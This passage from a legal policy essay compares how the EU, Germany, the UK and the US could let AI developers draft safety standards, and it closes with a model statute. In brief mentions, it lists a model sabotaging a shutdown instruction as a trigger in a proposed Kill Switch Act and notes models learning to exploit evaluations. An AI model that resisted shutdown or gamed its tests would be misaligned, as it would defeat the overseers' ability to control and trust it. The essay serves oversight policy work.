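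This could become a legal problem if the Commission made the code compulsory. Article 56(6) of the act let the Commission approve a code by an implementing act, "giving it general validity within the EU", according to its guidance on a separate code for AI-generated content. (Lawmakers amended the act in July 2026, so a reviewer should check the current wording.) Meta could then argue that the acceptable level of risk is an essential element, which only Parliament and the Council may decide. The Commission would answer that it was only spelling out duties already in Article 55. That answer would be stronger for a requirement to document tests than for a rule on when a developer must hold back a model.

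### Germany: parliament must decide essential matters

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has developed the *Wesentlichkeitstheorie*, or doctrine of essential matters, which requires parliament itself to decide matters essential to the exercise of fundamental rights. Under Article 80 of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, a statute that lets ministers issue regulations must specify the content, purpose and extent of that power. This requirement is stricter than the American intelligible principle test, and German courts enforce it more readily than American courts enforce theirs.

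The rule still leaves room for technical change. In its *Kalkar* decision of 1978, the court considered whether the Atomic Energy Act was a sufficient basis to license a new type of reactor. It held that only parliament could decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the choice affects citizens so profoundly. Once parliament had made that choice, it could require precautions according to "the state of science and technology" without listing them. The judges thought a fixed list would soon be out of date and might protect people less well. A German AI statute could probably refer to the state of the art in the same way, provided the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, had decided whom the law covered and what officials could do to them.

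Raetzke, in an expert statement to the Bundestag, concludes that the German constitution allows lawmakers to decide on political grounds for or against nuclear power, or for a longer or shorter operating period.

#### The nuclear phase-out

In June 2000 the federal government and the companies that ran Germany's nuclear plants agreed to end nuclear power. Each plant received an allowance of electricity it could still generate, based on about 32 years of operation, and would close after using it up. The companies could transfer allowances between plants. The government promised not to interfere with plants that met the legal safety requirements.

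Without a law, the agreement could not have taken away a plant's operating license. The Bundestag put the allowances into the Atomic Energy Act in 2002, so a company that exceeded its allowance would have broken the law. Members of parliament debated the bill in public and were legally free to reject it, a chance Congress did not have with the Accord. Critics complained that the members had merely ratified a bargain they could not realistically reopen, and they had a point about the politics, since changing one term might have brought down the whole deal.

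The Constitutional Court considered the agreement in its *Biblis A* decision of 19 February 2002, but on a narrower question than whether parliament had to approve the phase-out. German states supervise nuclear plants on the federal government's behalf, and the federal ministry can give them directives. *Kernkraftwerk Biblis-A Decision of the Federal Constitutional Court*, an article in the German Law Journal, reports that the ministry told the state of Hesse in October 1999 not to issue further authorizations for the Biblis A reactor without its consent. In an annex to the agreement, the ministry then promised to examine what measures the plant needed to keep operating safely. Hesse complained that the ministry was dealing with the operator behind its back.

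The court ruled against Hesse, holding that federal officials could talk directly to the operator and reach informal understandings while deciding what directive to give. They could not make a legally binding decision toward the operator, or a declaration that amounted to one, because that task belonged to Hesse. Judges Udo Di Fabio and Rudolf Mellinghoff dissented, arguing that officials should not be able to avoid the constitution's division of powers by acting informally.

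The majority's approach is close to that of the American judges who upheld the steel letters, and the dissenters shared some of Judge Leventhal's worries. *Biblis A* therefore gives a German minister support for negotiating testing with an AI developer, but not for imposing the result on anyone or promising the developer a permit that another authority has to grant.

Parliament later changed the bargain twice. In 2010 the Bundestag extended the plants' operation by an average of twelve years, and in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, it reversed itself and set fixed closing dates. The companies sued. The Bundesverfassungsgericht found the faster phase-out mostly constitutional (*Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, 2016). It held that the allowances were not property rights in themselves but shared the plants' protection as property, and two companies could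 no longer use all of their 2002 allowances. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion.

So even an agreement that parliament has enacted does not stop a later parliament from changing policy, though it can make the change expensive. An AI developer could hope for similar treatment if a statute gave it something specific and it invested in reliance on that. It could not expect this from a joint statement like the Accord. A purely German agreement would have limited scope anyway, because the AI Act applies directly in Germany and overrides conflicting national rules.

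### United Kingdom: agreements without a statute

British ministers act for the Crown, the legal name for the central government. In 1945 a government lawyer, Sir Granville Ram, advised that ministers could do anything an ordinary person may do unless a statute prevented it. Judges still disagree about how broad this power is, but they accept that the Crown can make contracts without a statute specifically authorising them. Parliament controls government spending, and an agreement cannot take away anyone's legal rights.

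CAISI needs authority under NIST's statutes for its testing, while its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), can rely on the ordinary powers of its parent department.

The government's power to act without a statute shrinks where Parliament has legislated. During the First World War, the government took over a London hotel as a military headquarters and denied that it owed the owners compensation. It relied on the prerogative, the powers that the Crown historically held without Parliament. But a statute already covered taking property for defense and provided for payment. In *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government had to follow the statute and pay. Leventhal would have decided the American steel case in much the same way.

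A British statute can limit ministers even before it takes effect. In 1988 Parliament passed a compensation scheme for victims of crime and let the home secretary choose when it would start. He never started it, and in 1993 the government announced that it would set up a cheaper scheme without using the statute. The House of Lords ruled against the home secretary by three to two in *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Fire Brigades Union* (1995). It held that he did not have to start the statutory scheme on any particular day, but he had to keep considering whether to start it and could not defeat Parliament's plan by adopting a scheme inconsistent with it.

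If Parliament passed an act on testing AI models and let a minister choose the starting date, the minister could not simply replace it with a weaker scheme agreed with developers. A bill that had not passed would not limit the minister in this way, just as the FRONTIER Act does not limit the American president. The minister also could not excuse a developer from an act already in force, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 makes it illegal for the executive to suspend laws without Parliament's consent. That rule would have made the TikTok letters very hard to defend in the United Kingdom.

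British officials also may not "fetter" their discretion, which means they cannot promise away their freedom to decide future cases on their merits. In 1918 British officials assured the Swedish owners of a ship, the *Amphitrite*, that it could leave a British port if it carried mostly approved goods, but then refused to let it leave. The owners sued for damages and lost, because the judge held that a government cannot bind its future executive action in this way. He said that commercial contracts are different and do bind the Crown. An official who promised OpenAI that Britain would never restrict its next model would be making the same kind of promise as the shipowners received.

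Officials may still have a policy. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords let a department refuse investment grants for items that cost less than £25, as long as it was willing to listen to any applicant with something new to say. So a British regulator could normally treat an outside audit as a sign of good practice, but it should also listen to a small developer that has tested its model another way.

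#### The AI Security Institute's agreements

The British government has signed memoranda with several developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 (Bathgate, *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*). The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* provides for the AI Security Institute (AISI) to get priority technical access to the company's frontier models. The memorandum runs for 36 months, and the science and technology secretary is a party on behalf of the Crown. AISI has a separate research memorandum with the company that covers, among other topics, monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer (AISI, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*).

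The Google DeepMind and OpenAI memoranda are both expressly voluntary and not legally binding. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* may lead to a new program for sharing technical information with AISI. It also states that it does not prejudice future procurement decisions, which prevents OpenAI from claiming that cooperation earned it a contract and leaves officials free to judge each purchase on its merits.

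These texts are easier to classify than the Accord because the parties expressly disclaimed legal force. The minister needed no AI statute to sign them, and they do not fetter anyone, since neither side has promised anything a court would enforce. But this also means Google DeepMind could end AISI's access at any time without breaking the law. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also describes AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards as voluntary. If ministers want access that a developer cannot withdraw, they will have to negotiate an enforceable contract or ask Parliament for a statute.

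### Stricter or looser than the United States

The three systems differ from the American one in who can sue at least as much as in what the executive may do. In *Parliament v Council*, the Court of Justice confirmed that the EU's main institutions and its member states can challenge an EU measure without proving that it affects them. The European Parliament could sue even though it had passed up a chance to block the border rules. In the United States, where members of Congress usually cannot sue to protect Congress's powers, a similar decision might never reach a court. It is harder for private parties to sue in the EU, because a company usually has to show that a measure concerns it directly and, in many cases, individually.

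In Germany, the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the Constitutional Court to review a statute even if it has not harmed them. Several states used this procedure to challenge the 2010 law extending the operating lives of nuclear plants (*Antrag auf Normenkontrolle des Gesetzes zur Laufzeitverlaengerung der Atomkraftwerke im Wortlaut*, published by Rhineland-Palatinate's environment ministry). The procedure covers only legal rules, so it could not be used to challenge a mere promise by a developer.

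British courts require a challenger to have only a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and in 1994 a campaign group successfully challenged government aid for a dam in Malaysia. The courts can also review decisions of some private bodies. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could review decisions of the City of London's takeover panel, which had no statutory powers at the time, because the panel performed a public function with the government's support. If British ministers relied on developers' standards meetings to regulate the industry, a small competitor might be able to challenge the resulting standards in court without waiting for an agency to adopt them.

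| | United States | European Union | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding agreement by the executive | Usually needs no specific statute | Must still respect other institutions' powers | Lawful if it stays informal | Lawful unless it conflicts with a statute |
| What the legislature must decide | General policy and limits | All essential elements | Matters essential to fundamental rights | Whatever Parliament chooses to decide |
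| Binding power for a private body | Only under an agency's control | Only narrow powers that courts can check | Only under a statute and state supervision | Whatever a statute allows |
| Who can sue without a personal loss | Almost no one | EU institutions and member states | Governments and a quarter of the Bundestag, against legal rules | Some campaign groups |

Of the four jurisdictions, the United Kingdom has the weakest legal limits on delegation. Parliament could pass a one-line act giving Google and OpenAI power to license every model in the country, and no British court could strike it down for delegating that power, though judges would read the act narrowly and might declare it incompatible with human rights. The protection that American challengers seek from the nondelegation doctrine would have to come from voters and members of Parliament.

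If six companies had signed the Accord in London or Berlin instead of Washington, it would probably have been just as lawful, since it binds nobody and displaces no statute. In Brussels, the Commission would have had to explain why it was endorsing private standards on a subject that Parliament and the Council had already regulated. It would also have had less reason to ask for those standards, because a company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU must already evaluate it and report serious incidents.

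## Writing a statute that lets developers draft standards

The EU was able to let outside experts draft its code of practice because lawmakers had already imposed the duties that the code spells out in detail. Congress could use developers' knowledge in a similar way by choosing the goal itself and letting developers propose ways to reach it. A public official would then accept, change or reject each proposal before it bound anyone else. American law already has several designs that divide the work this way.

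| Design | Who proposes | Who decides | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus standards | A private standards body | An agency, by rule | The agency |
| Negotiated rulemaking | A committee of affected groups and officials | The agency, after public comment | The agency |
| Self-regulatory organization | An industry body | A supervising agency | The industry body first, then the agency |
| Agreement under a statute | The company and officials together | Officials, within the statute's limits | Officials, with fines or in court |
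| Disclosure and audit duties | Each developer, for itself | The developer, within any minimum rules | An agency or attorney general |

### Consensus standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Under Circular A-119, issued by the White House budget office, these bodies must be open to interested parties, balance different interests, give members due process and a way to appeal, and work by general agreement. An agency may still reject a standard that would be ineffective.

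The standards meetings of the Accord's six companies would not qualify, because a group limited to large developers is neither open nor balanced. The companies could take a draft to an established standards body, where customers, academics and smaller rivals could also vote. But steel conduit makers packed such a vote in *Allied Tube*, so the agency would still need to judge the result for itself.

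Old standards can also be hard to remove. In 1971 OSHA used a temporary power to adopt existing standards without public comment. These standards included exposure limits for about 400 chemicals, most of them from a list that industrial hygienists had published in 1968. OSHA tried to update the limits all at once in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck down the new rule in 1992 because the agency had not justified each limit separately. Most of the 1971 limits still apply. An AI statute needs a quicker way to replace an outdated test.

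### Negotiated rulemaking

The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 lets an agency bring together a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, to represent the groups a rule would affect. If the members agree on a text, the agency uses it as the basis for a proposed rule as far as the law allows. The public can then comment as usual, and courts give the final rule no extra deference for having been negotiated.

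*USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996) shows how an agency can promise too much. Congress had told the Education Department to negotiate draft rules for companies that service student loans. According to the companies, an official promised that the department would follow any consensus unless it had compelling reasons not to. The companies agreed among themselves that they should not be liable for their mistakes. The department rejected this and also dropped a liability cap from its own draft.

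The companies sued and lost. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit wrote that the official's promise sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". He held that the act did not make the promise enforceable. If it had, public comments would have been pointless, because the department would already have committed itself to the industry's text. Officials who negotiate with AI developers should therefore promise to consider a consensus without promising to adopt it.

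Negotiation may not save much time. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese found in 1997 that the Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules took about as long as its other rules and were challenged in court more often.

### Self-regulatory organizations

Giving an agency the final say over privately drafted rules may satisfy a court and still do little good if the agency doesn't supervise the group that writes them. Stockbrokers' rules come from FINRA, whose proposals the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can reject or change. The SEC had similar powers over FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, but they did not prevent a scandal. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the association's Nasdaq market almost never quoted many leading stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more,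 at investors' expense. The SEC censured the association in 1996 for failing to police its dealers, and the dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle a suit by investors.

The electricity industry is a closer comparison for AI because its reliability standards were originally voluntary. After a blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people, Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit, drafts them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back. The commission can order NERC to address a subject but cannot write the standard itself.

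This can be slow. After freezing weather knocked out power plants in Texas in February 2011, federal staff and NERC recommended better winter preparation, but NERC issued voluntary guidance. Another winter storm in February 2021 caused blackouts across the state, and Texas attributed 246 deaths to the storm. That August, the commission approved a mandatory standard on winter preparation, which took effect in 2023. An AI statute should let the agency write a standard itself if the industry misses a deadline. That power would also help defend the statute in court, since the appeals courts in the horse-racing cases relied on the FTC's power to modify the private body's rules.

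### Agreements backed by a statute

The foreign-investment committee CFIUS negotiates terms with individual companies under a law that, as the Council on Foreign Relations article notes, requires those terms to be enforceable. Companies have a strong reason to sign because the president can otherwise block their deal, and a reason to comply because the committee can penalize them for violations. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaching a 2018 agreement by failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and failing to report some incidents promptly.

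The disadvantage is secrecy. Federal law keeps confidential most of what companies give the committee, so outsiders rarely see the terms, and two competitors can have different obligations without either knowing. An AI law based on this model should require officials to publish the terms, except for security details, and to offer similar terms to similar companies.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware used older laws in a similar way in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, which a non-profit controlled, and they could have gone to court to protect the non-profit's charitable purpose. They agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted conditions. Under these conditions, the non-profit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety questions.

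These conditions are more specific than anything in the Accord, and the officials who negotiated them have statutory duties to protect charitable assets. But the officials had this leverage only because OpenAI began as a charity and needed their cooperation, so they could not have demanded the same conditions from Meta.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have chosen disclosure instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, and protects its model weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or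 within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules for frameworks but allows only 72 hours to report incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits starting in 2028.

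All three states let the developer write its own framework. Under the California law, no official approves the framework, and the developer chooses the level of danger at which it will act. A company that set this level extremely high and disclosed how it did so might well comply. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, because it is easier to fine a company for breaking a specific promise than a vague one. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, so that office could demand more detail. An early version of the New York bill would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. The Illinois audits should make it easier to catch a company that ignores its own plan, but not to reject a weak plan.

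None of this raises a serious private nondelegation problem, because each framework binds only the company that wrote it. The weakness is that the legislatures have not decided how much risk is too much.

### Federal bills in late 2026

The FRONTIER Act would go further than the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, has three tiers:

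- **Any frontier developer** would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **A large developer**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework and hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows the framework.
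- **A very large developer**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether its safeguards are good enough.

The second kind of review, which assesses the plan itself, is the important advance on state law, because a company can perfectly follow a bad plan. The bill also carefully limits the power it gives private verifiers. A new under secretary of commerce would have to approve the methods they propose. Verifiers could report violations, but only public officials could sue or suspend a model.

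But the bill's drafting has gaps. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks by rule. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says frameworks would have to meet these requirements, but the section of the bill that creates the duty to write a framework and the penalty for violating it does not mention them. Verifiers could recommend corrections, and developers would have to describe their response, but the bill does not clearly require developers to make the corrections.

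The emergency power, by contrast, is too broad. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so the secretary could treat almost any worrying model as an emergency.

Critics have objected to other parts of the bill. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the earlier discussion draft could displace them too. The Institute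 for Law & AI called that draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

The AI Kill Switch Act would instead have developers build and maintain ways to slow or shut down their models, and have the homeland security secretary decide when they must use them. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the possible triggers, including a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths. This division is sensible because engineers know how to disable a system and elected officials can answer for the decision to do it.

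A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would leave developers much less to decide. It would require them to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also describes the planned Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write guidelines for tracking AI agents, and a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently.

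Developers have also drafted proposals. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint OpenAI published in June that would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block dangerous releases. In Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Neither document delegates anything, because a company's draft has no force unless Congress passes it.

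None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form. Democrats won both houses in November, and unpassed bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

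### Whether developers should draft at all

The best reason to involve developers is that they know things nobody else does. They see a model's behavior during training, months before an outsider can test it, and they can rewrite an evaluation in an afternoon when a model learns to exploit it. Liu adds that companies that help write rules have less reason to fight them. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues for independent industry self-regulation, with standards and outside evaluation, because technology changes faster than agencies can make rules. The organization runs self-regulation programs, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right that agencies are slower.

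The objection to letting developers draft standards is that they will write rules that suit themselves. The newsletter AI Central argues that the Accord's signatories already have all four layers, so turning the Accord into law would cost them little while forcing smaller and open-weight developers to build the same layers. It offers little evidence that every signatory has working versions of all four. But the concern about cost is sound, because an audit takes a far larger share of a small developer's budget.

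Developers might also write rules that are too weak. AI Central notes that the Accord's terms fall short of what several signatories had publicly demanded that same month. Exempting small companies doesn't fix this problem, and only an agency with its own technical staff can tell whether a test is too easy.

Congress should therefore take developers' advice on how to run a test, but keep for itself the choices about harms, coverage and acceptable risk.

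### The Accord's four layers as a statute

The outline below turns the Accord into law on that basis. Clauses 3 to 6 follow the Accord's four layers, as reproduced in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, with "should" changed to "shall". "The Secretary" is the secretary of commerce.

1. *Goal.* No covered developer may release a frontier model, or use one internally, unless its safeguards keep catastrophic risk low enough that the expected benefits to the public clearly outweigh it. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
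2. *Covered firms.* The Act covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. The Secretary may change the computing threshold by rule, but not to less than 10^25 or more than 10^27.
3. *Internal controls.* Each covered developer shall write and follow a plan to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and use. The plan shall address cyber, biological and chemical risks and unauthorized access to other systems. It shall meet minimum standards that the Secretary sets by rule, and the Secretary may order changes to a plan that does not.
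4. *Internal checking team.* A team separate from the people who build the models shall test whether the controls work and report to the board committee. No developer may punish an employee for reporting a problem to the committee or the Secretary.
5. *Outside evaluator.* At least once a year, an evaluator whom the Secretary has licensed and assigned shall examine the controls, with full access, and send the same report to the Secretary and the board committee. The developer shall pay a fixed fee to the Secretary, who pays the evaluator.
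6. *Board committee.* A committee of independent directors shall answer each finding within 30 days, with either a date for fixing the problem or reasons for disagreeing. The Secretary shall decide whether a disputed correction is necessary.
7. *Changing the standards.* Anyone may propose a standard. The Secretary may adopt a dated edition of it, with or without changes, after public comment. If a new danger cannot wait, the Secretary may issue a temporary standard for up to 180 days while taking comments. Each technical standard expires after two years unless the Secretary renews it.
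8. *Emergency orders.* The Secretary may suspend a model for up to 45 days on finding that a catastrophe is likely to occur before the ordinary procedures could prevent it. No official may restrict a model because of catastrophic risk except under this Act.
9. *Penalties.* The Attorney General may sue a developer in federal court for up to $1 million per day of violation or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.
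10. *Judicial review.* Anyone whom a standard injures may challenge it in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. A federal trial court shall hear a developer's challenge to an emergency order within five days.

Clause 1 makes the choice that the Accord leaves open. It should meet the intelligible-principle test because it specifies the harm and how to weigh it. The word "clearly" makes the clause stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which would accept a model whose benefits only just outweighed its risks. Another legislature might reasonably choose a different balance.

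Coverage is harder to get right. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass a new statute to cover it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Clause 2 lets the Secretary adjust coverage without further approval, within a range that Congress has fixed. It still leaves out a developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply, because it protects small companies from the full cost of compliance. Congress could narrow this gap by requiring every frontier developer to report serious incidents, as the FRONTIER Act does.

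The Secretary should make the binding decisions, and CAISI's staff should do the technical work. The FRONTIER Act would instead give most rulemaking to an under secretary whom the Secretary appoints. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a similar method of appointment for a health task force, partly because the health secretary could review the task force's decisions before they took effect. A statute that gives rulemaking to a subordinate should expressly let the Secretary review the subordinate's decisions before they take effect.

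Clause 5 stops developers from choosing or paying their own evaluators, and good evidence supports this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became far more truthful, and the plants cut their pollution. Frontier AI has far fewer qualified evaluators than Gujarat had pollution auditors, so random assignment may be impossible at first, but the Secretary could still choose among those available. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own verifiers and would protect the verifiers from almost all lawsuits, so the verifiers'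 main reason to be strict would be the threat of losing their license.

Under clause 7, the six companies could meet and send the Secretary a better test the next day. The test would bind their competitors only if the Secretary adopted it, and any later edition would need a new decision. The temporary standards would allow a quick response to a new danger, and their expiry date should prevent a repeat of the 1971 chemical limits. However, a small agency could struggle to keep up with the steady renewals.

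Penalties go through the courts because of *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury when the government seeks civil fines. It is unclear how far that ruling extends to other kinds of regulation, but suing in federal court avoids the question. The penalty includes a percentage because a fine of $1 million a day would be heavy for a company with $5 billion in revenue over three years (about $4.6 million a day) but trivial for Google, whose parent company takes in more than $1 billion a day.

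Clause 10 lets developers reach a judge sooner than the FRONTIER Act would. Under that bill, a provisional suspension could last up to 45 days, and no court could review it before a final order unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. The Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's models in June lasted 19 days, so a similar suspension under the bill could end before any judge considered whether the facts justified it. Judges may not understand the technical evidence in five days, and they should hesitate to overrule the Secretary on that evidence, but they can at least check that the Secretary has made the finding the statute requires.

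The last sentence of clause 8 comes from a similar provision in the FRONTIER Act. Without it, officials who found these procedures inconvenient could go back to using export controls or asking a developer for a delay it did not feel free to refuse.
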